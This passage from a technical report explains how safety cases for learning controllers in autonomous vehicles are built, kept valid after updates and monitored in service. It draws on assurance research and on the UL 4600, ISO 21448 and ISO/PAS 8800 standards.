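Such a breakdown can go wrong in the step from one requirement to the next. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and ends with a requirement to detect signs in 95% of video frames. If misses in separate frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be about one in 10 trillion. But a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame, because a branch covers part of it, can also score 95%, a problem that counting missed signs instead of missed frames avoids.

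### Frozen, updated and learning controllers

The premise that the tested policy is the deployed one is easiest to support for a frozen controller, whose weights never change after testing. Developers can compare a checksum of the installed weights with one from the test. Even so, the controller may behave differently with a replacement sensor or on a slower computer that delays its actions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a safety claim can lapse without an obvious failure, and lists possible causes including recalibrated sensors, new payloads, firmware updates and new users. Repeating some of the tests on the final hardware addresses some of these problems, and periodic checks in service address more.

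Each periodic update replaces the policy that the evidence describes. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that current practice calls for a full reassessment after retraining, because developers may be unable to predict the effect of even a small change in the training data.

A safety claim is hardest to support for a controller that learns in service, because its policy may have changed since it passed the tests. Developers can avoid this by running a fixed policy while a copy learns from the recorded missions. They then test the copy and install it if it passes. The controller adapts more slowly this way because its policy changes only at periodic updates.

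### Which tests an update reopens

Change impact analysis means working out which claims and evidence a change affects. It depends on links from each claim to its tests, and from each test to the policy version, simulator version and assumptions behind it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose sorting claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, setting priorities by how critical each claim is and how much the new evidence would cost. For the delivery vehicle, an analysis might look like this:

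| Change | What it reopens |
|---|---|
| New tyres, same policy | Matched trials of braking and steering; scenario results can stand if the new grip lies within the range already tested |
| New range sensors, same policy | The comparison of real and simulated readings; all scenarios if the errors or delays differ |
| A second site, same policy | The coverage table, and tests of whatever the new site adds |
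| A corrected simulator | Every result that depended on the faulty part |
| A retrained policy | All tests of behaviour, with and without the safety filter, and the matched trials |

The last row requires the most work. Even a local change in training can alter a policy's behaviour anywhere, so reopening everything is a reasonable starting point. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that criticises impact analyses for reopening more than they need to, which is a fair criticism for ordinary software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows targeted tests after minor changes and says that the system may need to be evaluated again after changes to core behaviour. But developers don't know whether retraining has changed a policy's core behaviour until they test it.

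Picardi and colleagues hope to reduce the work by retraining only part of a network and reassessing only the affected part of the assurance case, but they acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for doing this with models that learn incrementally. Freezing the other weights doesn't guarantee that the network's behaviour is preserved, because the retrained part can change the output for any input. This is how the student networks in the robot-arm study could forget the original colours even though the teacher network was frozen.

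A partial re-test therefore needs its own justification. The best one is that the change can't have affected the policy, as when its weights are identical and its inputs stay within the tested range. A mathematical limit on the update, like SafeAdapt's, can also justify a partial re-test if the problem is small enough. If neither applies, developers can rerun a random sample of the tests they want to skip. If 300 tests sampled from 30,000 all give the same result as before, at 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the 30,000 have changed. That could still be 300 scenarios, which may be too many if any involves a serious hazard.

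### Outside the tested conditions

The vehicle will sometimes encounter conditions its tests did not cover. A monitor then has to detect the change, and the vehicle has to do something safe, such as stop. Picardi and colleagues suggest building monitors from the assumptions in the assurance case. If a sign detector is less accurate in fog, a moisture sensor can trigger a warning when the air is too damp. If the detector reports a 30-mile-per-hour sign while satellite positioning places the car on a British motorway, the reading is probably false. Developers can support the premise that the vehicle will handle untested conditions safely by simulating many departures from the tested conditions and recording how often the monitor detects them and how the vehicle responds.

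The monitor may not recognise a departure from tested conditions that its designers never imagined, and stopping may itself be dangerous if the vehicle blocks a forklift lane. Simple physical limits help with the first problem because they don't require anyone to foresee the cause. If the vehicle brakes much less sharply than expected, it should slow down, whether the reason is ice, oil or a worn brake. For the second, developers have to choose a safe response for each part of the yard. They can also estimate the remaining risk. If the vehicle leaves its tested conditions in one mission in 1,000 and the monitor misses one departure in 20, the vehicle will continue undetected outside those conditions in one mission in 20,000. But the miss rate is based on departures that the testers thought of, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

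### An argument for controllers that keep learning

Bragg and Habli's 2018 argument takes change as normal. Its main claim is that a reinforcement-learning system is acceptably safe, and its strategy is to argue over the ways the system can reconfigure itself. Four claims support it:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can reconfigure safely, which means that what it learns introduces no new hazardous behaviour.
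- If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- It is safe in that state, usually with limited functions.

The system has to monitor itself continuously for leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. For the delivery vehicle, one could be a shrinking distance to obstacles. When an indicator worsens, the system reconfigures or moves to the fail-safe state.

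Forgetting is a strong defeater for the claim of safe reconfiguration. Suppose the vehicle learns from a month of forklift traffic and loses its skill in narrow yards. Its indicators will stay normal until it next enters a narrow yard. Developers therefore need both monitoring in service and retention tests in simulation, where they can send the policy back to any yard. Bragg and Habli show what developers would have to prove but not how, because they leave the verification evidence outside the scope of their paper.

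They also warn that tight limits on learning could prevent a system from discovering the safest behaviour. They raise the possibility of a system that writes its own safety argument as it learns, which they call highly contentious. One reason for caution is that a fault in the vehicle's sensing could corrupt its behaviour and its evidence at the same time.

### Assurance cases updated in operation

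Later work links the assurance case to measurements taken in service. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, introduced safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a claim to a measurement and a threshold, and the claim is in doubt if the measurement crosses the threshold. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain that the indicators should show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. For the delivery vehicle, one indicator could count situations that match no test scenario, and another could compare real stopping distances with simulated ones.

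Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such measurements into a running level of confidence. They divide an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it:

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

In their example, a detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty because the data may have faults that don't show up in the counts.

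Adding new observations to these totals would make the assurance case slow to react. Ten missed cones in a row would lower belief only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Herd and Heinemann instead let confidence grow gradually while there are no violations and cut it immediately when one occurs, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability and should not be read as a failure rate. Their monitor also requires the true number of cones, which CARLA provides in simulation. A car on a real road would need another source, and if that source used the same camera, it might miss the same cones.

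In Abeywickrama and colleagues' design, a claim reopens when confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 0.95. Their paper implements only the design-time part, with software that redraws the argument when verification results change. Reopening a claim needn't mean stopping the vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a shift in operating data may not make operation immediately unsafe, but may still undermine the data engineers used to set a monitor's threshold.

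### Do structured arguments expose weak evidence?

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Leveson recommends looking for ways the system could be unsafe instead. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

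Supporters reply that weak evidence is easier to find in a diagram than in hundreds of pages of prose. Sivakumar's safety case for the model car supports this, since a reader can see that the same four hand-picked scenarios are used as evidence for three different claims. It also supports the critics, because the diagram's structure didn't prevent this reuse. The delivery vehicle's swapped labels also remained in the published version.

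The diagram notation seems to help mainly people who are already looking for faults. Developers can appoint a reviewer to try to defeat the argument, and keep the defeated claims in the diagram. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes generic templates for defeaters, which give such a reviewer somewhere to start, though a team could also fill them in as a formality. A fair experiment would hide known faults in several assurance cases, give some reviewers a diagram and others plain prose, and count the faults each group finds.

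### What the three standards ask

The third and current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case that spans their whole life. It doesn't prescribe particular tests. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, it focuses on the quality of the safety argument. Every claim needs evidence based on objective data. The standard lists hazards and other topics to consider, but UL expects developers to add their own and describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Working through the lists therefore doesn't prove that the scenarios cover the domain.

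ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a system's specification or performance, rather than by faults. One example is a driving policy that works as trained but still hits a wall printed with a picture of a road. The current edition is the first, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that developers have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is unlikely enough to meet unknown unsafe ones. They need the premises about coverage and sample size to do this, and a simulator can supply direct evidence only about the known scenarios. The Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

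ISO/PAS 8800 extends two standards to AI, ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics. Its first edition, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is still current. ISO considers applications of AI too varied for detailed universal requirements, so it asks developers to build a safety argument for each project. According to Hawkins, every component test needs pass and fail criteria, and developers must assess how differences between the development computer and the vehicle's hardware could affect safety. They must also report any part of the input range where the system doesn't meet its requirements. Other clauses cover virtual and physical testing, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval.

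Both ISO documents apply to series-production road vehicles. They would not cover a delivery vehicle that never leaves a private yard, though its developers could still use them as a guide.
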